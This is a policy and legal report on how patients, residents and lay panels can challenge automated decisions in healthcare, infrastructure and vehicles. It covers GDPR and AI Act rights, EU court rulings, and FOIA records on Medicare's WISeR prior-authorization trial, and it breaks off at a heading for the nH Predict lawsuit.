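# Lay review and redress for automated decisions in medicine, infrastructure and other safety-critical sectors

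## Automated decisions, and the ways a person can challenge them

An automated decision is one that software makes, or that a person makes while relying substantially on software's output. Health insurers use software to sort requests for treatment, transplant services use scoring formulas to rank patients for organs, and software in a driverless car controls when the car brakes. There are also proposals to use software to choose which customers lose electricity in a shortage. These sectors are safety-critical because a wrong decision can injure or kill someone, or take away a service they depend on. The organisation that uses a system to make decisions is called its deployer, and it is often not the company that built the system.

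Someone who thinks a decision was wrong wants redress, which can be a reversal, a correction, compensation, or a change to the system that produced the decision. To seek it, they need standing, the recognised right to bring a complaint, request or petition. The person who reviews the decision may be a judge, a doctor, an engineer, or a lay reviewer, meaning someone who is not a professional in the field concerned. Lay status depends on the field, so a heart surgeon on a panel about a nuclear plant is a layperson.

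Much of the software in these sectors only advises a human, who has the final say. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) distinguishes these systems, usually called decision support, from those that decide autonomously. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to contest significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which excludes much of what hospitals and insurers do. An official can misuse a sound prediction or correct a bad one, so a person challenging a decision also has to find out what the human did with the recommendation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that this makes a challenge harder to build.

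### One person's decision, everyone's system

A decision to refuse treatment or assign a place on a transplant list affects a specific patient. That patient knows that something happened and can say what should have happened instead.

Power rationing is different because the people affected receive no individual decision. A utility might install software that picks which districts lose power when supply runs short, with engineers setting months ahead how much weight to give hospitals, factories and the cost of restarting a production line. A resident who runs an oxygen machine at home is certainly harmed when their street loses power, but some street had to lose it, and the resident cannot show that it should have been another one without challenging the whole scheme of priorities. A similar problem arises when a car maker changes how confident its software must be that an object is a pedestrian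 before the car brakes. The change slightly alters the risk to everyone who crosses a road. Nobody has an injury to complain of before a crash, and after one the injured person's claim will focus on that crash more than on the setting.

Decisions about systems rarely have an obvious complainant. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) supports this indirectly, finding that where AI causes tangible harm to identifiable individuals, the people directly affected usually start the challenge. Thinking about the subject has also tended to focus on individuals. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, which made contestability a core principle. Submitters disagreed about what contestability was, but shared the view that it existed to protect individuals.

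Huang and Grote distinguish contestability, which concerns one decision about one person, from "justification", which concerns whether anyone should be using the model on the population at all. The burden of proof also differs, since a person contesting a decision has to find the error, whereas developers and deployers have to show that a system is reliable. That allocation is sensible, but it leaves open who may object when their evidence is poor.

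The categories overlap. One refusal may come from a fault that has caused a thousand other refusals, and a single appeal sometimes reveals the fault.

### A refused injection, step by step

For a challenge to succeed, a person must first learn that software was involved, then have standing, get evidence, obtain a second decision, receive an answer to the points raised, and get a remedy. A failure at an early step usually makes the later ones irrelevant. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, sets out three requirements with much the same content: channels that people can find and use, review by a forum they recognise as impartial, and remedies that fix the problem.

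Marian Doyle, an invented patient, is a 72-year-old retired school cook in Ohio with pain running down one leg from a damaged disc. Her doctor wants to give her an epidural steroid injection. Ohio is one of six states in which Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65 or disabled, has been testing AI-assisted prior authorization since January 2026. The Federal Register (2025) defines prior authorization as a provider's request for provisional approval of coverage before the patient receives the service and before anyone submits a claim. *Spinal Pain Management*, published by CGS Medicare, the contractor that handles Medicare claims in Ohio, sets out the public criteria for the injection. The pain must have lasted at least four weeks, and the patient must either be unable to tolerate non-invasive care or have medical documentation that four weeks of it failed. Marian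 did six weeks of physical therapy, but the therapist's notes never reached her doctor's file, and the private technology company that reviews requests for Medicare turns hers down.

Marian may not learn from the refusal letter that software had a part in the decision. The letter goes to her doctor, with a copy to her. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets the letter's minimum contents, which include a tracking number, a detailed explanation of the refusal and directions for trying again. They don't include a statement that software took part. Marian may well assume that a doctor read her file and said no, and she would be partly right, since CMS promises in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that a human clinician reviews every refusal. Some people are told even less. Lyons and colleagues recount findings by the AI Now Institute, a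 research group, that American state governments using algorithms had repeatedly failed to tell people that a decision existed, or had explained it badly, or had given too little information about how to appeal. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes a real patient in a position like Marian's, Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had driven two and a half hours for the same kind of injection every quarter for years. He learned of the new requirement when he arrived for one of them.

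CMS lets Marian's doctor resubmit the request as often as the doctor likes, but it doesn't give Marian that right. She can appeal only a denied claim, and no claim exists until she has had the injection. Her doctor could give her the injection anyway, after a formal notice of non-coverage. Medicare would then deny the claim, and she would have all the ordinary appeal rights. Marian must therefore accept a treatment she may have to pay for before she can appeal in her own name. If she cannot risk the bill, she depends on her doctor's willingness to do more paperwork.

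The evidence Marian needs is simple. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) identifies three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker to reverse a decision by its own standards: wrong information about the person, neglected information that would have overridden the result, and disagreement among equally well-supported models. Marian has the first kind, and she can use it without understanding the software, provided the letter's explanation is specific enough to tell her that therapy was supposedly missing. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that shows a serious possibility of error, which ought to trigger a review, from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Her appointment receipts might be enough for a review, and the therapist's notes should be enough to overturn the decision. If she suspected a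 wider problem, such as the software regularly misreading notes from small clinics, she would need records about the system itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to get the roughly 1,000 pages on the Medicare trial that Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*.

When the doctor resubmits with the notes attached, the request goes back to the same company. The doctor can ask to speak to one of the company's clinicians, who must have relevant specialist expertise, but the company receives a share of the savings from refusals that stand. CMS has built in audits, lower payments for inaccurate decisions and no payment where a claims appeal succeeds, and the company bears the cost of every resubmission. These measures reduce the temptation to refuse but do not make the reviewer independent.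 Abiri would want a private body's internal appeals unit to be structurally separate, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it.

After a successful challenge, the new decision could be made by a human working without the software, or by the software with corrected data. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that under European law, a person loses the Article 22 safeguards if a human makes the new decision, because it no longer rests solely on automated processing, but they could challenge a new automated decision again.

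Marian should at least hear back quickly, because CMS expects the company to answer most requests within three days and urgent ones within two. By contrast, in a survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues cite, 230 had appealed against a platform's moderation decision, and some complained that they never got a reply. A response duty is a legal obligation to answer, often by a deadline and with reasons. It addresses that failure but does not guarantee a good answer. A second letter can arrive on time and repeat the first one word for word, which is why Abiri asks for a duty to respond to the substantial points a person has made.

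If the company approves, the approval lasts 120 days and Marian gets her injection. That remedies the refusal but not the extra weeks of pain, and the next patient from the same therapy clinic may have the same problem with missing notes. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, outcomes and resulting rule changes, along with petitions to amend the rules, so that a correction for one person can benefit others.

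### Contestation and recourse

Marian could have reacted to her letter in another way. "I did the therapy and the file missed it" is contestation, because she argues that the decision was wrong and should be reversed. "Do four weeks of therapy and apply again" is recourse, because she accepts the decision as correct and changes her circumstances to get a different result. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the fact that the decision is meant to reflect has to change. Recourse changes that fact so that the decision changes with it, while contestation seeks to correct the decision because the fact already favours the person.

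Computer scientists have done far more work on recourse than on contestation, and deployers would understandably find recourse more comfortable. Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative and forward-looking, while contestation is adversarial and looks back at a possible mistake, which may bring embarrassment or liability. The two also require different information. Recourse advice has to identify something a person can change, such as savings or work experience. A discrimination complaint concerns traits the person cannot change, such as race or age, so an explanation written for one purpose may be useless for the other. For Marian, good recourse advice would mean repeating treatment she has already finished. A household that buys a generator because rationing software keeps cutting power to its street has also taken recourse, but at its own expense and without changing the software's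 priorities.

Lawyers use "recourse" in nearly the opposite sense. Lyons and colleagues note that legal recourse means righting a wrong, for instance through compensation. In this report, the term for that is "redress".

### Appeals, councils and juries

Marian's challenge is an individual appeal, in which one person asks for one decision to change. In collective review, a group examines a system or a long run of its decisions, and can do so before anyone is hurt. Two common forms are citizen councils and citizens' juries. A citizen council is a permanent body of local or affected people that oversees a facility or system. A citizens' jury is a temporary group that hears evidence and makes recommendations. Its members are usually chosen by a lottery that balances the group by traits such as age and sex. Either could review the braking threshold or the rationing priorities, where no individual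 has much of a case, but neither is much help to someone who needs an injection this month.

A review body's power to investigate is separate from its power to change what the deployer does. If its decisions are binding, the deployer must carry them out, as an insurer must when a tribunal reverses a refusal. If they are advisory, the deployer may disregard them. Under a response duty, which falls between the two, the deployer may refuse but must give reasons. Abiri treats such a duty as a condition for public panels that help write rules for AI, because their work seems ceremonial unless the institution receiving it must either adopt it or justify departing from it. Dependence on the organisation under review can also weaken a panel by limiting the data it sees and the follow-through it gets. Abiri finds both problems in the oversight bodies that social media companies have set up.

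### Why lay people at all

The people who live beside a plant or under a rationing scheme bear the risk, so on most views of fairness they should have a say in how much risk there is. They also know things that are missing from the records. Marian knew about her therapy, and the resident with the oxygen machine knows that it is there, though the utility may not. Residents usually don't work for the operator, although some will in a town with one big employer, so they have less reason to defend a system that the operator has already paid for.

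The main doubt about lay review is that technical safety judgments need experts. A lay panel that tried to revalidate a braking system, for example, would do it badly. Huang and Grote say that ordinary people cannot reasonably be expected to evaluate a model's reliability, because this takes statistical, computational and methodological training. They favour a division of labour in which experts test, audit and monitor models, and the public is assured that this has been done to proper standards.

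But a safety decision usually involves more than the validation. Engineers can estimate how many needless stops and how many missed pedestrians would follow from each braking threshold. Choosing a threshold means deciding which errors to tolerate, which Freiesleben and colleagues call an ethical choice when discussing similar thresholds in lending and cheating detection. An engineer's training gives no special authority to make that choice. But the choice is only as good as the estimates, so a panel has to judge whether to believe them. Citizens' juries offer some evidence of how well lay people can do this when given time and briefing. How well they do also depends on whether the panel can consult an expert who does not work for the operator.

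## Legal rights to an explanation and to data

A person who appeals against one decision and a panel that reviews a whole system both need information that the deployer holds. Two European Union laws entitle people to some of it. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers personal data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its Article 86 contains a right to an explanation. On paper, the two laws together are fairly useful to a patient refused public healthcare, but much less useful to someone whose scan was misread and almost useless to residents whose street loses power.

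### Access to personal data

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask a controller whether it holds data about them and get a copy if it does. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data. This is usually the deployer, but it can also be an outside company that supplies a score. Controllers normally have a month to reply, which is slow for someone waiting for treatment.

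This right applies whether or not software had any part in the decision. Suppose Marian Doyle, the invented Ohio patient whose therapy notes never reached her file, lived in Vienna and a public insurer there refused her injection. She could ask for her data, see that the notes were missing and demand a correction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed that the right of access exists so that people can check whether their data are correct, and that it extends to a profile a company has computed about someone.

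For a mistake like Marian's, access to her data is worth more than the better-known right to an explanation, because she only needs to show the gap in the file. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives individuals some rights to the kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision. They also propose letting people rerun the model with corrected information to see whether the answer changes, which Article 15 does not mention.

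### What "solely automated" means

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The rule is stricter in medicine, because a decision based on health data also requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

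Where Article 22 applies, the controller must tell people that it is using automated decision-making, and they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). These rights therefore depend heavily on whether a decision counts as based "solely" on automated processing. If a promise that a clinician looks at every refusal, like the one CMS makes to Medicare patients, were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, few patients would benefit from the article.

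The Court of Justice's *Case C-634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, made that kind of avoidance harder. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

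If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank generally would not have known how the score worked. The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a controller can break it even if no individual objects.

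A hospital that buys a risk score from a software company and nearly always follows it is in much the same position as the bank in SCHUFA. But a patient relying on that judgment would need evidence of how often doctors depart from the score, and Article 15 covers only her own data, not hospital-wide statistics. Part of the reasoning also fits poorly where the hospital runs its own software and employs the doctor who signs the decision. The judges were worried that one company would make the decision while another held the information behind it, whereas here the hospital does both. SCHUFA probably covers cases where doctors approve scores without real review, but it does not turn ordinary decision support into automated decision-making.

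### What the explanation must contain

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit assessor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. Either there had been an error or the company had described a different calculation from the one the operator relied on.

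The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. The company must set out the procedure and principles that it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complex. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

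An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted CK to get much more, including the formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had used the rule it described. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposals. Its standard is more useful for understanding a decision than for testing the system. Freiesleben and colleagues show that a counterfactual explanation can at most reveal that the model errs somewhere near a person's case, which is not a sufficient reason to reverse the decision.

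### Trade secrets

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps by its owner to keep it secret. The weights in a scoring model can easily meet this definition. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance like this. A controller that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. It can still allow the controller to withhold part of an explanation to protect secrecy.

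So in a medical case, an official might inspect a model's weights even if the patient never sees them. How much that helps the patient depends on whether the official can understand them. The judgment does not specify whether a company must hand over the material without being asked, and CK had already complained to the authority and gone through the courts. An Austrian court had decided in her favour in October 2019. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, and according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still had to decide the case.

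### Article 86 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The right to an explanation belongs to any "affected person subject to a decision", and the deployer must provide the explanation. Unlike the GDPR, the article does not require the system to have used personal data.

The deployer must have taken the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. For medicine, this is the most important phrase in the article because it omits the word "solely". A nurse who looks at a triage score and then decides who waits has taken a decision on the basis of an output, even if the nurse sometimes overrules the score.

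The system must also be a high-risk one listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Most of the entries relevant to patients are in point 5, on essential services. Point 5 includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. It also includes systems that triage emergency patients or rank emergency calls. A public insurer's refusal of treatment therefore seems to be covered, but a private insurer's refusal under an existing policy probably is not, since the entry on health insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing.

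Some systems can leave the high-risk category even though their use is on the list. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, says the exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, among other things. AlgoSoc worries that companies will use them to classify their own systems out of the rules. The danger is real but limited in medicine, because systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and a score that predicts how ill somebody is seems to do that. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, notes that providers who exempt themselves must still enter the system in an EU database, so outsiders can at least see the claim.

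The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person does not have to prove harm first, but a deployer can dispute whether the decision is significant enough to qualify.

Someone who meets all these conditions can get a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A patient could learn from it what the human did with the system's recommendation, which is otherwise hard to find out. But the article sets no deadline, and it does not entitle anyone to a second decision or to the underlying records, although other parts of the Act require deployers to keep some of them.

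The last two paragraphs of Article 86 narrow the right further. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can create exceptions. The article also does not apply where another EU law, mainly the GDPR, already provides the same right.

### Infrastructure, vehicles and medical devices

Article 86 expressly excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The reason may be that a component that shuts down a substation makes no decision about a named person. But the people who lose power as a result have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

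Whether rationing software counts as a safety component makes little difference under Article 86. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises draft guidelines that were open to Commission consultation until June 2026. Under the draft, a system is high-risk under point 2 only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and its user is an officially designated "critical entity". Software that detects anomalies in power load distribution or grid stability is covered, but software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid is not, provided that other systems handle the core safety functions. A program that chooses which districts to disconnect could be classified either way. If it is a safety component, Article 86 explicitly excludes it, and if it is not, Article 86 does not apply because the program isn't a high-risk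 system under point 2.

The GDPR may help the resident with the oxygen machine a little more. If the utility keeps a register of customers who depend on electrical medical equipment, she can ask whether she is on it and have a mistake corrected. She cannot use the GDPR to learn why her district ranks below the next one, unless the ranking used data about her.

The AI Act's road traffic entry covers systems that manage traffic, such as those that adjust traffic lights. A car's braking software falls under vehicle approval law, and only a handful of the Act's articles apply to such products, not including Articles 85 and 86. A pedestrian hit by the car is more likely to get evidence through a compensation claim, such as one under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

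The Act treats AI that counts as a medical device as high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment. National Law Review therefore lists medical devices separately from the "stand-alone" systems of Annex III. Article 86 refers only to Annex III, so it does not cover software that looks for tumours on a scan. Emergency triage software may also be a medical device, but it would still be on the Annex III list, so the better reading is that Article 86 covers it.

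Article 86 therefore lets a patient ask what part AI played in deciding how long she waited in the emergency department, but not what part it played in missing her fracture. She still has a right to her medical records, and her doctor may have a professional duty to explain, but neither comes from Article 86.

### Complaints under Article 85

Article 85 of the AI Act gives standing to many more people than Article 86. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it, even if they have not suffered from a decision themselves. A residents' association could complain about a safety component in the local grid even though none of its members could demand an explanation under Article 86.

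This complaint route is broadly open, but Article 85 does not promise the complainant a ruling or a remedy. The authority must take complaints into account in its inspections and handle them under its own procedures. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights. For example, when the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, the Court of Justice confirmed that courts can fully review such a rejection.

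Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also obtain an AI system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced this procedure by rewriting Article 77 of the AI Act. Someone who suspects that a triage system discriminates might do better to approach one of these bodies than to ask for the documents without help.

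### When Article 86 takes effect

Article 86 already formally applies. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* has no exception for Article 86's chapter. But the Omnibus, which came into force six days before that date, postponed the rules that classify and regulate Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The equivalent rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

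Since August 2026, people have had a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems, but the rule that makes a system high-risk does not yet apply. A claimant could respond that Annex III already plainly lists triage systems. Article 111, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, is a more serious obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the new date in December 2027, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. This includes every system in use today. Article 86 probably gives patients no enforceable right before December 2027.

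Article 86 may not help her for some time afterwards either, because the exemption for older systems applies to the type and model, not to the individual copy. Article 86 would not cover a triage program that a private hospital bought in 2029 if the first copy had gone on sale in 2027 and the design was unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Software companies revise their products often, so people will presumably argue about which revisions are significant enough to end the exemption.

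The delay also postpones a separate provision that will require deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Until it applies, people may not know that they have anything to ask about. Further delay is possible, although nobody has announced any. The EU blamed the postponement partly on missing technical standards, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

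### Does Article 86 add anything to the GDPR?

AlgoSoc gives the case on both sides. On the sceptical side, the Commission left the right out of its original proposal, trusting that testing, risk management and human oversight would prevent most harm and that existing law would deal with the rest. SCHUFA then widened Article 22 of the GDPR to include some decisions in which a human has the last word. Because Article 86 applies only where the GDPR does not already provide the right, each extension of Article 22 leaves fewer decisions for Article 86 to cover. AlgoSoc even suggests that people might find it easier to ask a national court for a system's technical documentation and logs.

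AlgoSoc credits Article 86 with covering decisions that the GDPR right misses. Some of these use no personal data. In many others, software only filters cases or gives advice, as when a public body's algorithm picks out possible fraudsters for officials to investigate. The person affected can also ask the deployer directly for an explanation, without starting legal proceedings, and may learn enough to decide whether proceedings are worthwhile.

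AlgoSoc wrote before the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, which strengthened the sceptics' case where a decision is fully automated. But the ruling did not help people subject to advisory systems, which include most clinical software. Article 86 adds nothing for infrastructure. On balance it does add something for patients, though only in the few medical uses that Annex III names, and it does not yet apply.

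The GDPR may also change. Freshfields reports that a second package of amendments, on data and cybersecurity, is still under negotiation, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027. The Commission's proposal for that package reworded Article 22.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The EU forbids significant decisions by software alone, with exceptions, while the UK now generally permits them with safeguards. The controller must give the person information about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they want it.

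Health data have a tighter rule, which broadly requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest, so the change gives British lenders more freedom than British hospitals. The 2025 Act also replaces the argument over the word "solely" with a test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The test must take into account how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. If a clinician approved refusals in bulk without opening the files, that would presumably not count as meaningful involvement.

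The UK has no counterpart to Article 86, so a patient whose doctor relied on an advisory system has only the ordinary right to a copy of her data. Both Luxembourg rulings came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may take account of them but do not have to follow them.

### The rights in four cases

The table covers events in the EU after the relevant high-risk rules have begun to apply, involving a system new enough to fall under the AI Act. The answers in the two GDPR columns are roughly the same in the UK.

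| Case | Copy of personal data (GDPR Article 15) | Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22) | Explanation from the deployer (AI Act Article 86) | Complaint to the market surveillance authority (AI Act Article 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused treatment | Yes | Only if software decided alone or its output was decisive | Yes for a public insurer or a company acting for one; probably not for a private insurer | Yes, if the system is on the Annex III list |
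| Diagnostic scan | Yes, including the image and the recorded result | Rarely, because a doctor normally makes the diagnosis | No | Yes, under the rules for products |
| Emergency triage | Yes | Only if staff almost always follow the score | Yes | Yes |
| Power cut | Only data about the customer, such as an entry on a medical priority register | No, if the software ranked districts without using personal data | No | Yes, if the software is a safety component and the utility is a designated critical entity |

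## Obtaining records through information requests and lawsuits

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR or of Article 86, so Marian Doyle cannot make anyone in Ohio explain what software did with her doctor's request. Americans who want that kind of evidence usually use two older tools, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and discovery. FOIA lets anyone ask a federal agency for records it holds. In discovery, someone who sues a company can ask the court to make it hand over documents relevant to the claim. Both tools have recently produced many documents about AI in health insurance, but the public still knows little about the AI itself.

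### How the Medicare trial works

Marian's request failed under a trial program called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The program runs in Ohio, Arizona, New Jersey, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to last until the end of 2031. Tahir reports that it covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including spinal injections like Marian's and implanted nerve stimulators. Private Medicare plans have long required prior authorization for many treatments, but traditional Medicare rarely did.

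Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. As in Marian's case, the company has 72 hours to answer most requests, and a clinician must review every refusal. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, and the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) adds that WISeR excludes emergency care and services that Medicare covers only for inpatients.

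Paying the companies a share of the savings is unusual, because the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed only for the cost of their reviews. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) puts the share at up to 20 percent. At that rate, a company could earn $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure, which it would lose if the patient won an appeal. CMS's justification starts from an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

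In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. This also affects people seeking evidence, because FOIA covers federal agencies' records, and much of a company's information about its own software may never reach CMS.

### From request to release

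EFF could request records about the trial without being a patient. On 29 January, four weeks into the trial, Noble (2026), in *Freedom of Information Act Request*, asked CMS on EFF's behalf for 14 categories of record. They included the contracts, the payment formula, every company's application to take part, and any audits. EFF also asked for tests of the software for accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations (plausible but false output). Two of the categories covered whatever CMS had produced for earlier requesters, which is an easy way to benefit from a search the agency has already done.

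EFF asked CMS to waive its fees, arguing in part that EFF counts as a news organisation. It also asked CMS to expedite the request, saying that patients were already at risk. By law, CMS had ten days to decide whether to expedite and twenty working days to answer the request itself. CMS acknowledged the request on 14 February, but on 24 March its website still listed the projected response date as "Undetermined".

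EFF sued the next day in federal court in San Francisco. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) seeks the records, a fee waiver and legal costs. *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the suit does not ask the court to stop WISeR. A FOIA suit can only enforce the right to records, so winning would not overturn any refusals made under WISeR.

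EFF published about 1,000 pages on 8 September, 222 days after its request. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

### What the WISeR records show

According to one internal status report, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. CMS cuts a company's pay if its decisions are late or inaccurate, but EFF found in the programme's reporting guide that the cut is only 5 to 10 percent. In the example of the $1,000 procedure, the company's $200 would fall to $180 at worst. Losing an appeal would cost it the whole $200, so the scheme properly penalises a wrong refusal only if somebody appeals.

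Records show that about a month before the launch in Ohio, Innovaccer, the company that handles the state's requests, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Because CMS had refused to delay, Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Some features were still unfinished in April. On a feedback form in March, doctors' offices described waits of weeks and patients crying in pain, and one reported cases that had gone more than a month and a half without the tracking number they needed. At least part of Ohio's early trouble was therefore not caused by an aggressive algorithm.

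The October release contained letters from CMS to four of the six companies. Hanson describes them in detail:

- CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
- It told Zyter, in Arizona, that it had learned that no decision letters had gone out to doctors or patients.
- It questioned Virtix, in Washington, about blank or incomplete letters and about its pattern of refusals.
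- It demanded a plan from Innovaccer to fix a web portal that had missed an extended deadline, and threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had dealt with most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a shortened start-up period and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review.

These are mostly administrative failures, but they make decisions harder to contest, because a patient whose letter is blank or never arrives has nothing to argue against. Hanson notes, though, that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. The best public figures on delay came instead from a hospital association's April survey of 16 Washington hospitals. Procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

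### What the records leave out

Even after both releases, EFF says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data trained them. It is also unclear whether WISeR has any safeguards against bias or wrongful refusals. EFF asked for records of tests of the software, but its summary of the documents it has received mentions none. The summary lists applications from 66 companies, including the six that CMS chose. The applications presumably describe the companies' tools, but the companies wrote them to get selected.

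The refusal counts cannot fill this gap, because even a complete count would not show which refusals were wrong. A company might refuse many requests because its software or its clinicians are too strict, or because doctors new to the process leave out paperwork.

Texas officials said that 62 percent of requests were approved initially and 84 percent after human review, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited in EFF's complaint. The rate in private Medicare plans is above 92 percent. EFF reads these figures as a sign that the AI refuses too much, but they could equally support CMS, since they suggest that human reviewers do reverse many of the initial decisions. Choosing between these readings would require knowing what changed between the first decision and the second, particularly whether doctors had sent in missing notes.

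CMS has answered critics mainly by pointing to its promise of clinician review. Its public description of WISeR adds that the clinicians are licensed and follow standardised, evidence-based procedures, and that coverage rules have not changed. CMS wrote that description before the October release, so it does not address the newest documents. The Dispute Index reports that EFF's October analysis questioned whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software, and their being licensed does not show that they do. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the trial, responded to the low approval rates by saying that some variation from private plans was to be expected at the outset.

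### What has changed since

CMS has required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit. The law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reported this on 2 September, six days before EFF published its first batch. The letters to the other companies date from the winter. So the disclosures let outsiders check CMS's supervision, but they did not prompt it.

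Congress has so far not stopped WISeR. In June a House committee approved a bill that would have barred federal money for the trial, but it stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The current temporary spending law expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents may try to use its replacement to end the trial. WISeR could also expand. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained discusses adding more urgent services in later years, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

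### The nH Predict lawsuit

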